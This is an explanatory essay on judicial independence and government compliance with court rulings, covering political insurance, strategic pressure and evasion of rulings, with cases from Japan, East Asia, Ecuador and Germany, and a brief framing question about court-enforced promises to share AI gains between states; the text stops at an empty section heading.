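# Why governments obey courts, and whether courts can guarantee promises about AI gains

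## Why a government's obedience to courts needs explaining

Judicial review is a court's power to set aside laws or government acts that conflict with the constitution or other higher law. Courts in most democracies have some form of this power. But a court commands no army and raises no taxes, so when it rules against the government, it depends on the government's own officials to carry out the ruling. Alexander Hamilton conceded this in 1788 when he defended the proposed American constitution in *The Federalist*, writing that the judges would have no influence over "either the sword or the purse".

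If a company refuses to pay a debt, a judge can send officers of the state to seize its assets. But when the state itself loses a case, no higher authority can seize the state's assets, as Versteeg (2026) points out in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, an overview for American appellate judges.

Governments nonetheless obey courts, sometimes to their own great harm. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tape recordings of his White House conversations. Nixon had the tapes and headed the executive branch, but he handed them over and resigned about two weeks after the ruling. Russian President Boris Yeltsin instead shut down his country's young Constitutional Court during the constitutional crisis of 1993, after it had reviewed and blocked some of his policies. The court that reopened under a new constitution had less power to restrain him.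 Because a government that loses a case can take either course, its obedience needs explaining.

### Independence and compliance

Courts with similar protections on paper can behave very differently, so scholars distinguish formal from actual independence. Formal independence means the legal protections judges have, such as fixed terms, secure pay and limits on removal. Actual independence is how far judges decide cases without regard to what the government wants. Compliance means that the government does what a ruling requires, in substance and on time.

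Scholars use the middle term, "actual independence", in different ways. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2012), in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence*, found two ideas in it. A judge has autonomy if her decisions reflect her own view of the case, and influence if those decisions also take effect when officials would rather ignore them. A judge whose rulings are ignored may be fully autonomous but has no influence. It is clearer to use "actual independence" only for autonomy and to treat whether rulings take effect as a matter of compliance.

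A court can be independent even if its judges consider public opinion and lack the last word on the constitution. Canada's parliament can override some rulings of its Supreme Court, yet few people doubt that the court is independent. Versteeg proposes the more practical test of whether judges can restrain politicians when it matters most without suffering retaliation.

Compliance needs to be distinguished from independence because a court that always defers to the government is never disobeyed. Imagine two courts that each issue twenty routine rulings against the government in a year and also face ten cases that matter a great deal to the government. The first court avoids all ten or decides them as the government wishes. The government obeys its twenty adverse rulings, so its compliance rate is 100 per cent. The second court rules against the government in all ten, and the government obeys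 six of those rulings along with the twenty routine ones. Its rate is 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent, but only this court made the government do anything it seriously did not want to do. This selection problem arises because judges choose, within limits, which conflicts with the government to take on, and they consider the likely response. If they expect officials to ignore their rulings, they may stop ruling against them. Kapiszewski and Taylor (2012), in *Compliance*, therefore treat obedience as affecting both what judges decide and how much power they have.

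### What a losing government can do

Nixon's course was compliance. A government that does not want to comply has at least five others.

Evasion means claiming to respect a ruling while avoiding its effect, for example by delaying, reading the ruling narrowly or passing a nearly identical law. After the US Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional in 1954, several southern states passed "pupil placement" laws that did not mention race. Officials then used the laws' criteria to assign Black children to much the same schools as before.

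Defiance is open refusal to do what a ruling requires. For example, Poland's government refused to publish some of the Constitutional Tribunal's decisions during a conflict with the Tribunal that began in 2015.

A government can also strip the court of jurisdiction over a class of cases. After 2010, Hungary's governing party removed many fiscal matters from review by the Constitutional Court.

Court-packing means adding seats to a court, or emptying existing ones early, so that the government can fill them with its own choices. In 2016 Arizona's legislature enlarged the state supreme court from five judges to seven, and Georgia's went from seven to nine. Supporters in both states cited the workload, and opponents called it packing. Sobreira (2026), in *How Courts Die*, lists the removal of judges next to packing in a typology of "court taming". The two belong together because both give the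 government vacancies to fill.

A court is captured when it still formally works but reliably rules for those who control its membership. Capture usually results from several steps. The Hungarian government, for example, changed the nomination rules so that it could put forward candidates without the opposition's agreement. It also enlarged the court, which by Versteeg's account let it appoint "rubber-stamp judges". A captured court can be more useful to a ruler than a closed one, because its judgments make his acts look legal.

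Packing a court with supporters changes every later ruling, unlike an act of defiance, which everyone can see and which concerns only one. A packed court may issue no rulings that the government wants to disobey, so a country's compliance record can improve while its court stops restraining the government.

How difficult or risky these responses are depends on who else holds power. Executive power is concentrated when one leader or party controls the executive, the legislature and appointments, which makes each response easier or safer. The government then has the legislative majority it needs to pass a new statute that evades a ruling, remove a court's jurisdiction or add seats. If that majority is large enough to amend the constitution, as Hungary's was with over two-thirds of parliament, the court may have no higher law under which to strike down the change. Control of appointments lets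 the government fill any new seats, without which packing the court would not help it. Open defiance is also less risky, because the bodies that would normally punish it, by impeachment, prosecution or a refusal to vote funds, answer to the same people who are defying the court.

Even a friendly legislature may refuse to act against a court. Arizona's legislature rejected the enlargement of the state's supreme court in 2011 and 2015 before it passed the bill. But once a determined majority moves against a court, the judges have few defences of their own. They can declare the attack unconstitutional, but that ruling also depends on the compliance of the people it restrains.

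### Why politicians might want courts they cannot control

It may seem strange that a majority would not abolish such a body. Landes and Posner's *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975) gives the best-known economic answer. It treats legislation as a set of bargains in which an interest group offers the legislature votes, money or other support in exchange for a favourable law. How much the group will offer depends on how long it expects the law to last.

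Legislative procedure provides part of this durability, because repeal is slow and opponents can block it. That protection would do little if judges took instructions from the current majority, because a new majority could have them interpret the old law so narrowly that it had no effect, without repealing it. Independent judges prevent this by enforcing a statute as the legislature that passed it understood it. So legislators who want to get more in return for their bargains have a reason to tolerate judges who will sometimes rule against them.

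Suppose a law gives an industry a tax break worth $10 million a year. If, after the first year, there is a 50% chance each year that compliant judges will let a new majority undo it, the tax break would last two years on average and yield an expected $20 million. If independent judges cut that yearly risk to 10%, the same law would last ten years on average and yield an expected $100 million, without discounting.

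The same reasoning underlies any court-backed guarantee, meaning a state's promise of future benefits that the beneficiary can enforce by suing. Such a promise is worth more than the goodwill of the government that made it only if judges will hold a later government to it even when that government would rather not keep it.

This argument shows that legislators as a group gain from independent courts over time, but not why the legislature of any particular year should refrain from attacking them. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, objected that Landes and Posner ignored the collective-action problems that stand in the way of keeping courts independent. In a collective-action problem, everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. A majority that brings the courts under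 its control today gets the whole benefit of escaping its predecessors' bargains, while the damage to the credibility of legislation falls largely on later majorities. Landes and Posner therefore explain what independent courts are for better than they explain how those courts survive, and anyone who relies on a promise needs them to survive.

### How scholars measure independence and compliance

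Neither actual independence nor compliance is easy to observe, and researchers have mostly fallen back on written rules, expert ratings or counts of rulings.

Written rules are the easiest evidence of judicial independence to collect and the least informative. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton compared 13 cross-national measures and found that indicators of formal and actual independence were at best weakly correlated and in some cases negatively related. Even the measures of formal independence did not agree strongly with each other. One reason is that the same rule can strengthen or weaken independence. Life tenure shields judges from the next government, but it also entrenches judges the last government used to pack the court. Pozas-Loyo and Ríos-Figueroa (2006), in *When and Why "Law" and "Reality" Coincide*, argue that formal rules may predict, overstate or understate actual independence, depending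 on how power is distributed among the ruling political groups.

The most widely used expert ratings come from the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, which scores countries on hundreds of political features. In its 2025 codebook, V-Dem asks specialists on each country how often the high court, in cases that matter to the government, adopts the government's position regardless of what the judges think the law requires, from 0 (always) to 4 (never). A separate question asks how often the government complies with important high-court decisions "with which it disagrees", from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Other questions cover arbitrary removals of judges and politically motivated increases in their number. V-Dem typically consults five experts per country on such questions, according to its *Varieties of Democracy Dataset*, and uses a statistical model to combine their answers into one score.

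The words "with which it disagrees" are meant to reduce the selection problem by excluding rulings that a government would have obeyed anyway, but they cannot remove it. If a court has stopped issuing unwelcome decisions, the experts have almost nothing to rate and must guess what would happen if it issued one. Users of V-Dem's index of judicial constraints on the executive can also miss the distinction between independence and compliance, because the index combines those items with a rating of whether the executive respects the constitution. A timid court with an obedient government and a bold court with a disobedient one could therefore end up with similar scores. The separate items are more useful for studying why governments obey.

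Expert ratings also have more general problems. They record informed impressions, and a court's reputation may lag behind its conduct. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton found that older measures had larger errors and more gaps in poorer countries. A researcher who checks a result against several measures therefore tends to be left with the countries on which the measures already agree, and becomes too confident in the result. Linzer and Staton (2022), in *A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012*, built a combined score for 200 countries to address these defects. Epperly noted in *Measures of De Facto Judicial Independence* that such scores became popular before anyone had studied their validity. *When Do Courts Resist* (2026) criticizes V-Dem's indicators for capturing what executives do to courts but not how the courts respond.

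Counting rulings avoids relying on reputation. In *Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with supreme court opinions*, Spriggs (1997) found that US federal agencies generally complied with the Supreme Court, though sometimes in ways that served their own interests. But counts are subject to the selection problem, because they include only the cases that judges chose to hear and decide, and published decisions may be only some of those. Correcting for this requires data on how far political pressure shaped each decision and what officials did afterwards. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton found no such data on a worldwide scale.

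A low count can also mislead. Judges who are unsure how a state should change a policy sometimes deliberately write a loose order to leave room for officials who know local conditions. *Rational Remedies* (2019) links such orders to lower compliance with rulings on states' international obligations, and concludes that disobedience is not by itself a clear sign of a weak court.

A ranking of countries is therefore poor evidence about why governments obey courts. Versteeg recommends following a single system over time and watching for changes that reduce a court's ability to rule against the majority, especially changes made soon after rulings the majority disliked. This approach also shows what a government could have done instead of obeying, and what stopped it.

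### The explanations to test

Political insurance is the theory that politicians accept independent courts because they may lose power and then need protection. Another theory is that governments obey to avoid public backlash, which includes protests and the loss of votes or support when people see a government disobey a court. Courts may also be useful to rulers while they are in power. According to Tamir Moustafa, Egypt's President Anwar Sadat created an independent constitutional court to attract foreign investors, and for years the government obeyed its rulings to keep those investors. Officials may also obey because they think they should.

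All these motives arise inside a state, among people who vote there, hold office there or can take their money elsewhere. Some proposals for advanced AI would have a leading state, one far ahead in the technology, promise lagging states a share of its gains, and would let courts enforce the promise. Would a government obey a ruling to pay very large sums to foreigners when AI had made it stronger than any of their states?

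## Courts as political insurance in Japan, Mongolia, South Korea and Taiwan

The theory of political insurance grew out of a comparison between the United States and Japan. After the Second World War, American politicians mostly left federal judges alone once appointed, while Japanese judges depended for postings and pay rises on a Supreme Court that one party had appointed for most of that period. Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, explained the difference by what politicians in each country expected from elections. Democrats and Republicans alternate in office, so both gain from a custom of leaving judges alone. Each party gives up some influence while it governs, but the custom protects its laws when its opponents govern. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed without a break from 1955 to 1993, so it would have given up the same influence for protection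 it had almost no use for.

### How Japan managed its judges

An American federal trial judge normally keeps the same job in the same city and earns the same salary as every other federal trial judge. A Japanese judge starts in her late twenties, straight from the national training institute, and moves to a new post about every three years. The Secretariat, the Supreme Court's administrative office, decides whether that post is in Tokyo or a provincial branch and how fast she moves up the pay scale. The constitution formally protects her independence by binding judges only to their conscience and the law and forbidding pay cuts, but the Secretariat can still promote some judges more slowly than others.

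In *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* (2001), Ramseyer and Rasmusen tested whether the Secretariat used this power against judges who had ruled against the LDP. They calculated how much of the ten years after a sensitive ruling each judge spent in prestigious administrative posts and how much in branch offices. They then compared judges with similar seniority, education, output and earlier postings.

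One set of cases concerned Article 9 of the constitution, which forbids Japan to maintain armed forces. Successive LDP governments kept the Self-Defense Forces anyway. Of 47 lower-court judges who ruled on these forces or on American bases in Japan, five held one or the other unconstitutional. Those five spent less of the following decade in prestigious posts than the others did. The estimated difference was 0.40 of the decade, but the loss in actual time would be somewhat smaller because the model adjusts for judges who spent none or all of the decade in such posts.

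A Secretariat of conservative judges might have done the same without considering the LDP. Cases about electoral districts help separate the two explanations. Into the 1970s the LDP relied on rural districts that kept their seats as people moved to the cities. In one case the plaintiffs complained that some votes counted five times as much as others. The party's leaders later turned towards urban voters, and the Supreme Court began to hold the old districts unconstitutional. Among 89 judges who ruled on such cases, the few who struck down national districts before 1984 spent more of the following decade in branch offices, with an estimated effect of 0.61 on the same scale. Judges who struck them down later suffered no detectable penalty.

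The timing matches the change in the party's interests, but it also matches the change in the Supreme Court's case law, so senior judges may simply have punished colleagues for departing from precedent. Preliminary injunctions, which stop the government from acting until a court has decided the case, are better evidence on this point because higher courts reversed only five of those in the sample. Ramseyer and Rasmusen followed 130 judges who had decided requests for such injunctions in the 1960s. Each injunction against the national government was associated with about 0.12 less time in prestigious posts. Injunctions against local governments, many of which the LDP no longer controlled, had no clear effect.

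Pay may have depended on politics too. Among about 500 judges hired between 1959 and 1968, members of the left-wing Young Jurists League waited almost a year longer than their colleagues for their first post with personnel duties, when the typical wait was about 21 years. Some observers treat that post as a sign that a judge has reached a certain pay grade. The difference is no longer statistically significant if the model uses logarithms.

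These estimates are based on few dissenting judges. Ramseyer and Rasmusen also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to find one. In two-tailed tests, neither the penalty for the Article 9 rulings nor the penalty for granting injunctions would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that judges were penalized is stronger when the tests are taken together, because they cover different disputes and mostly show effects in the same direction.

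### Politicians or senior judges

In *The Japanese Judiciary*, Haley (2003) describes the same career system as run by the judges themselves. Career judges staff the personnel office and draw up the lists from which the cabinet makes its appointments. Only two judges had ever been denied reappointment, and in both cases senior judges, not the cabinet, had left the name off the list. Judges in effect chose the chief justice as well. Two months before a new chief justice took office in February 1990, the outgoing one visited Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu to tell him whom the judges had picked, and Kaifu did not object. An official explained that the government would have had no way to find out whether a candidate was suitable.

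Haley's claim is about the judiciary as a whole. He accepts that senior judges in Japan supervise junior ones, so he could agree that judges who made unwelcome rulings got worse postings and still deny that politicians were involved.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen reply that the prime minister could approve every nominee because the people proposing them knew he could say no. Japan's lawyers and law professors leaned left for much of the period, yet the judges who chose nominees for the Supreme Court did not put leftists forward. A prime minister's record of appointments would look the same whether he had no power over the judges or so much that he never needed to overrule them.

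The LDP's loss of office in 1993 offered a way to tell these explanations apart. If the party's hold on power had kept the system in place, the system should have loosened once that hold broke, but it hardly did. The next two prime ministers to make appointments filled nine Supreme Court seats, and Haley found that eight of the appointees came from the usual senior posts. The exception was Hisako Takahashi, a labour ministry official and the first woman on the court. A Socialist prime minister then picked a chief justice whom an LDP cabinet had first appointed to the court. Ramseyer (2005), in *The Case for Managed Judges*, compared lower-court promotions before and after 1993 and also found "surprisingly little change".

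This favours Haley, but the test was short, because the LDP returned to government in a coalition by mid-1994 and judges and politicians had little time to get used to its absence. In later work, Ramseyer also stresses a nonpartisan benefit of managing judges' careers, which is that uniform rulings let people predict the outcome of a lawsuit and settle it out of court. Japanese judges who obstructed national policy probably risked their careers, but neither side has shown that politicians ordered the penalties.

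### Three courts designed under different balances of power

In Japan, a party managed judges who were already in place, or at least tolerated others managing them. Tom Ginsburg asked why politicians create strong courts in the first place. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), he compared the constitutional courts of Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea and argued that courts were stronger where power was more evenly divided when politicians designed them. Parties that all fear ending up in opposition want a court that can protect whoever loses, whereas a party sure of governing wants a weak one.

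Taiwan's court was created when political power was less divided than in the other three countries. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist Party dominated the politics of the 1947 constitution, which it adopted on the Chinese mainland and took to Taiwan in 1949. Members of the constitutional court, the Council of Grand Justices, served renewable nine-year terms, and at first only government bodies could bring cases to it. In 1954 the Council allowed legislators elected on the mainland in the late 1940s to stay in office until new elections there became possible. After a 1957 ruling displeased the legislature, legislators passed a law requiring a three-quarters majority of the justices for any interpretation of the constitution. In 1960 the Council held that the justice ministry must hand over control of the lower courts to the judicial branch, which the government took twenty years to do.

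The Council grew bolder as the party's monopoly weakened. In 1990, three years after the end of martial law, it ordered the ageing mainland legislators to leave office by the end of 1991, and they did. But President Lee Teng-hui also wanted them gone, so their departure is weaker evidence of obedience to the court than it seems.

South Korea's politicians wrote their constitution in 1987 under far greater uncertainty. Mass protests had forced the military-backed government to accept a free presidential election. The government's candidate, Roh Tae-woo, and the opposition leaders Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung each had a real chance of winning. Roh won that December with about 37% of the vote, against 28% and 27% for the two Kims. Before the vote, their parties had agreed to create a Constitutional Court. The president, the legislature and the chief justice of the Supreme Court each choose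 three of its nine justices. The court can strike down statutes, decide impeachments and dissolve parties. Individuals can also complain to it directly that the state has violated their rights.

South Korea's Constitutional Court has become one of the strongest in Asia. It has struck down hundreds of statutory provisions and unanimously removed two impeached presidents, Park Geun-hye in 2017 and Yoon Suk Yeol in 2025. Both left office. In each case at least two-thirds of the legislature had already voted to impeach, so a president who refused to leave would have been defying the legislature as well as the court.

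Mongolia falls between the two. The former communists won a large majority in the country's first multiparty elections in 1990, but they faced an opposition whose protests had forced them to hold those elections. The 1992 constitution created a court, the Tsets, that any citizen could petition. The drafters also let parliament resist the court by rejecting a panel's initial ruling, after which the full court had to decide.

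The Tsets used its powers early, and parliament resisted. In 1996, after a democratic coalition had won its first election, the court ruled that members of parliament could not also serve as ministers. Parliament amended the constitution in 1999 to allow it, and the Tsets struck down the amendments in 2000. That December parliament passed the same amendments again, and this time they stood. Parliament had evaded the court's ruling, but it had a better excuse than most legislatures that do this, because it was using its own power to amend the constitution.

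The ranking of the three courts fits Ginsburg's argument, and later work found a similar pattern elsewhere. Jodi Finkel argued that Mexico's long-ruling party gave the Supreme Court new powers of judicial review in 1994 because the party feared losing office. But three cases cannot rule out other explanations. South Korea differed from Taiwan in many ways besides its number of serious parties, and its court was created four decades later, when constitutional courts had become common in new democracies.

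Taiwan also shows that the balance of power at a court's founding does not permanently determine its strength. The Council of Grand Justices began to act differently under much the same constitution because the politics around it had changed. Once a court's founders have left power, it needs the support of politicians who never agreed to create it.

### When restraint pays

A party that respects the courts while it governs needs a reason to believe that its opponents will do the same when they govern. *When the Devil Turns …* (Stephenson 2003) treats this as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can respond to each other's earlier actions. An independent court then helps the parties maintain mutual restraint. Each party holds back while it governs because it expects the other to do so in turn, and because attacking the court would end the arrangement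 for both.

In Stephenson's model, the arrangement survives only if competition is strong enough that each party expects to spend time in opposition. The parties must also be patient, since restraint comes first and protection later, and risk-averse, meaning that they would accept a lower average result to avoid a very bad one. The court's doctrine must be moderate, because a government loses more from restraint than it gains from later protection if judges block too much of its programme.

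A simplified model, which is not Stephenson's own, illustrates how these conditions interact. Two parties compete for power. In each period, governing without restraint is worth 1 to the party in office, and governing under an independent court is worth r. Being in opposition is worth c to a party that a court protects and 0 to a party without protection. The chance that a party will hold power in any later period is p. It values a benefit in the next period at a fraction d of the same benefit now. If either party attacks the court, restraint ends for good.

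A governing party that attacks the court gains 1 − r immediately. From the next period on, it lives in an unrestrained system, worth p on average, where it could have had a restrained one worth pr + (1 − p)c. The second amount minus the first is (1 − p)c − p(1 − r), which is the protection the party would have enjoyed in opposition minus the cost of restraint while governing. Adding up all later periods, each with its weight, multiplies this by d/(1 − d). Restraint therefore lasts only if

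(1 − r) ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × [(1 − p)c − p(1 − r)]

The left side is the temptation to attack the court now, and the right side is the value of keeping it. The table starts from r = 0.8, c = 0.4, d = 0.8 and p = 0.5, and then changes one number at a time.

| Case | Gain from attacking the court now | Value of keeping it | Does restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Stronger incumbent (p = 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.16 | No |
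| Less patient parties (d = 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.15 | No |
| More intrusive court (r = 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| Court that protects the opposition less (c = 0.25) | 0.2 | 0.1 | No |

The stronger party decides the outcome. If its chance of governing is 0.6, its rival's is 0.4. The rival values the court at 0.64 and wants to keep it, but that does not help once the stronger party takes office. With the other starting values unchanged, restraint fails when the stronger party's p rises above about 0.58. Above two-thirds, the right side is negative, so the party would not restrain itself however patient it was. The LDP's expectations before 1993 were well above that level, and those of a state with a lasting lead in AI would be too.

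The table leaves out risk aversion because it treats the payoffs as measuring how much the parties value each outcome. Suppose c is only 0.2 and the other starting values stay the same. Restrained politics then gives a party 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances, and unrestrained politics gives it 1 or 0. Both average 0.5, so a party that cared only about averages would attack the court. Now suppose the parties care about the square root of these payoffs, a standard way to represent a dislike of risk. Attacking the court gains a party about 0.11 now, but keeping it is worth about 0.68, so the court survives even though it doesn't raise either party's average payoff.

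### Testing whether the insurance works

Courts work as political insurance only if they protect leaders who have lost power. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, tested this with data on what happened to national leaders after they left office between 1960 and 2004. Where courts were more independent, former leaders were significantly more likely to escape punishment such as exile, imprisonment or death. The link held in richer and poorer countries and in older and newer democracies. But the courts may not be the cause, because in a political culture where winners do not jail losers, they would probably also leave judges alone.

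Demand for insurance depends as much on how bad it would be to lose office as on how likely a loss is. In the illustration, being in opposition without a court's protection was worth 0. If it means prison and is worth −0.2, a party with p = 0.6 values the court at 0.48, well above the temptation of 0.2, and restraint lasts where it failed before. Counting how often governments change hands therefore helps measure the chance of losing office but leaves out how bad losing would be.

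Autocrats have the most to fear from losing power. In *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, Davis (2024) asked whether this makes them tolerate independent judges. She estimated each regime's risk of collapse in a given year from the leader's age, civil unrest and economic crises. She compared this risk with Linzer and Staton's combined score of judicial independence, which runs from 0 to 1, across 2,212 country-years from 1960 to 2010. Each additional unit of risk was associated with a 0.015 higher score (standard error 0.006).

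That is a small effect. Single-party rule went with a score 0.039 higher than the comparison group, and rule by one dominant person with a score 0.026 lower. The direction of the result supports the insurance theory, but Davis infers the motive. Autocrats under threat may allow independent courts because they want protection later, or because they are too weak to control the judges. In *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, Boston and colleagues make a similar argument about legislatures. If a legislature passes few laws and cannot check judges, the courts fill the gap and become independent without any politician choosing it.

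### When competition makes courts less independent

The evidence that fits the theory worst comes from weak democracies. In *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, Aydın (2013) compared 97 countries with contested elections, using averages for 2000 to 2008. She measured competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs, and independence by experts' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how free judges in their own country were from political influence. Her regression allowed the effect of competition to vary with the strength of civil liberties, her proxy for the quality of democracy. It controlled for income, legal tradition, constitutional protections and whether the country had a presidential or parliamentary system.

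Competition had opposite effects in advanced and weak democracies. Going from the least to the most competition raised the predicted independence of courts from about 4 points to 7 in a hypothetical advanced democracy, but lowered it from about 6 to 2 in a hypothetical weak one. Aydın found a statistically significant positive effect only in countries with strong civil liberties (0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1), and a significant negative effect only in those with very weak ones (0.3 or less).

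These predictions deserve little trust where competition is low. Only 13 of the 97 countries scored below half on competition, and it is hard to believe that a weak democracy with a dominant party would typically have more independent judges than an advanced one with a dominant party. Aydın also compared countries with each other rather than following them as competition changed, and she acknowledges that courts might also influence competition. Her results did keep the same signs when she used other measures of competition and democracy.

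Maria Popova had already proposed a mechanism, often called strategic pressure. She compared Russian and Ukrainian courts during the parliamentary campaigns of 2002 and 2003. Ukraine's elections were more competitive, yet its politicians interfered more with the courts. Aydın reports Popova's explanation that competition in such countries gives incumbents more to gain from obedient judges and makes more cases politically important, but doesn't give incumbents more to lose by interfering.

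Controlling the courts can bring very large gains where parties are weak. An established party with local branches and loyal voters can survive a hostile judgment, but a party built around one politician may collapse if a judge removes that politician from the ballot, and a small party may not recover if a court closes its newspaper or cuts off its money. Incumbents who might lose the next election then have a reason to control the judges beforehand.

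The illustration assumed that a party's chance of holding power does not depend on who controls the courts. Suppose instead that attacking the court raises the attacker's chance from 0.5 to 0.6 in every later period, because obedient judges disqualify its rivals. The unrestrained system is then worth 0.6 on average, the same as the restrained one. The value of keeping the court falls from 0.4 to zero and the party attacks, although it would have held back under the starting values. Even a rise to just over 0.55 would be enough to make it attack.

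A leader who fears prison after losing office therefore has a strong reason to want fair judges if he loses, and an equally strong reason to use unfair ones to avoid losing. Leaders are more likely to protect courts as insurance when judges cannot easily decide the next election and the losers can expect to compete again. Strategic pressure on judges is more likely when a few rulings could keep an incumbent in office and he would face few consequences for interfering.

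This may also explain why Davis and Popova reach different results. Most autocrats who lose power lose it through coups or uprisings, and a friendly judge can do little to stop either. A court can offer such a ruler some protection afterwards. In a weak democracy with real elections, controlling the judges can keep a ruler from losing power. Timing probably matters as well, since a ruling against a rival can help within days, while a reputation for judicial independence takes years to build and is of little use to an incumbent facing an election next month.

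A secure ruler in a weak democracy may leave judges alone because there is less need to interfere. Popova's comparison implies that this is why Russian politicians interfered less in 2003. Their restraint doesn't show that they would have obeyed a ruling that threatened their hold on power.

The political damage a government suffers for interfering with a court depends largely on public backlash, which incumbents can misjudge. In late 2004 Ecuador's president, Lucio Gutiérrez, was facing corruption charges and had just survived an attempt to impeach him. He and his allies in Congress dismissed 27 of the Supreme Court's 31 judges and replaced them with supporters. When the new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, Ecuadorians rioted, and in 2005 Congress removed Gutiérrez from office.

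## Public support and obedience to Germany's Constitutional Court

Few governments go as far as Ecuador's did, but more are tempted to obey a ruling only in part and hope that voters do not mind. Georg Vanberg studied this temptation in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2004). Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has long enjoyed more public trust than the country's politicians. Vanberg had published a first version of his model in 2001.

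A German government cannot easily pack this court. It has two eight-judge panels, called senates. Each house of parliament chooses half the judges, by a two-thirds majority, for a single 12-year term. The two largest parties therefore shared out the right to nominate judges and sometimes let a smaller partner fill a seat (Engel 2017, *Does Efficiency Trump Legality?*). A government that dislikes a ruling can rarely change the judges, so it has to decide how to respond to the ruling.

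### When evasion pays

When the court strikes down a statute, the majority that passed it usually has to write the replacement, and it benefits from keeping as much of the old law as it can. According to Vanberg's chapter *Transparency and Judicial Deference*, this risks a public backlash only if enough voters notice that the majority is evading the ruling and support the court enough to punish the majority for it. He calls the likelihood that voters notice "transparency". It is higher in cases that attract public attention and lower when the policy is complicated.

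Suppose the majority would gain 10 from evading a ruling and lose 30 in a backlash if voters noticed. If there is a 50% chance that voters notice, the expected loss is 15, so the majority does better to comply. If the chance is only 20%, the expected loss is 6, so it does better to evade. The threshold is a one in three chance. Weaker support for the court has the same effect as a lower chance of being noticed. If the majority would lose only 15 in a backlash, the expected loss at a 50% chance is 7.5, so it does better to evade.

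Judges can foresee when parliament is likely to evade a ruling. Suppose they believe a law is unconstitutional. They gain 4 points if they strike it down and parliament obeys, lose 6 if parliament evades the ruling and shows how weak they are, and gain nothing if they uphold the law. They will strike it down only if they think the chance of obedience is above 60%. So they strike it down, and parliament complies, when voters would probably notice evasion, but they uphold it when evasion would go unseen. An observer would find no evasion in either case, which is the selection problem again. In this example, parliament evades a ruling only when the judges have misjudged what it will do.

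Judges have reason to be cautious only if they lose something when politicians ignore them. In *Mobilizing the Public*, Grundmanns built a related model in which the government always evades the ruling if nobody is watching, so the court's decision changes nothing. Grundmanns assumes that judges in that position rule as they think right, partly because they can cite the decision later, when people may be paying attention.

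Germany's large parties have alternated in office, so political insurance could also explain why they left the court alone. But insurance gives them much the same reason to respect every ruling, whereas Vanberg's account predicts that a parliament will obey a court in some cases and evade it in others, depending on what voters want and what they can see.

### Party money and classroom crosses

Germany has given public money to its political parties since 1959. By the late 1980s the scheme included a "base amount", a fixed sum for every party that won at least 2% of the vote in a federal election. In 1992 the court held that the base amount violated the parties' independence from the state, because it loosened the link between a party's public funding and its ability to attract votes, donations and members.

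In 1994 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed a new law that would give each party one Deutschmark for each vote it won and another 0.30 for each of its first 5 million votes. Every party with at least 5 million votes would therefore receive the same bonus of 1.5 million marks. Vanberg and several constitutional lawyers consider this bonus essentially the old base amount in another form.

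The parties had a lot to gain from evasion, because they were legislating about their own income, and little reason to fear that voters would notice. Few people read a funding formula, and the opposition politicians who would normally expose a government's evasion belonged to parties that received the money too. Fifteen Social Democratic members refused to vote for the law because they doubted that it was constitutional, and President Richard von Weizsäcker signed it only after a long delay. But such objections cost a party votes only if voters hear about them. Parliament kept a bonus of this kind when it next revised the law. The court was still setting limits three decades after its ruling. In a 2023 press release, the court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) explained that a party may not receive more from the state than it raises itself, and that state funding is also subject to an absolute limit.

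Vanberg finds similar behaviour in the United States. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress could not veto the decisions of executive agencies by a simple resolution. Congress removed such "legislative vetoes" from some statutes, but political scientist Louis Fisher counted more than 200 new statutes containing them over the next decade. Agencies and congressional committees had reached an arrangement that suited both, and few voters would have known what a legislative veto was.

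The dispute over crucifixes was highly visible. A Bavarian school regulation required a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. Parents who followed the philosopher Rudolf Steiner objected to their children having to learn "beneath the cross", and in August 1995 the court held that the requirement violated religious freedom. Church leaders condemned the ruling, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl called it "incomprehensible". The court issued a hasty press release saying that it had "misformulated" the ruling's first sentence, which seemed to suggest that only state-mandated crosses were unlawful. A judge in the majority wrote a newspaper article explaining why court rulings deserve respect. More than 30,000 people demonstrated against the decision in Munich, and a campaign in Bavaria collected over 700,000 signatures.

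That December the Bavarian parliament passed a new rule that again put a cross in every classroom. If parents objected for "genuine and acceptable reasons", the head teacher had to seek a compromise that took the majority's wishes into account as far as possible, but the rule did not say that the cross had to come down. A judge of the court later joked in a lecture, "There are more crucifixes hanging in Bavarian schoolrooms now than before the decision." In 1999, however, Germany's highest administrative court held that a school must remove the cross if the parents' objection is serious and no agreement is possible.

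Transparency did not protect this ruling, because so many voters sided with the government. If evasion is again worth 10 to the government and everyone notices it, voters who defend the court subtract 5 from that value, but voters who want the crosses add 15. Evasion is then worth 20, twice as much as if nobody had noticed. Bavaria's politicians still presented their law as implementing the ruling, although the state's premier, Edmund Stoiber, had vowed that the crucifixes would stay. They may have feared losing the support of people who disliked the ruling but would not accept open defiance, a position that some politicians and commentators took at the time.

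### What the judges struck down

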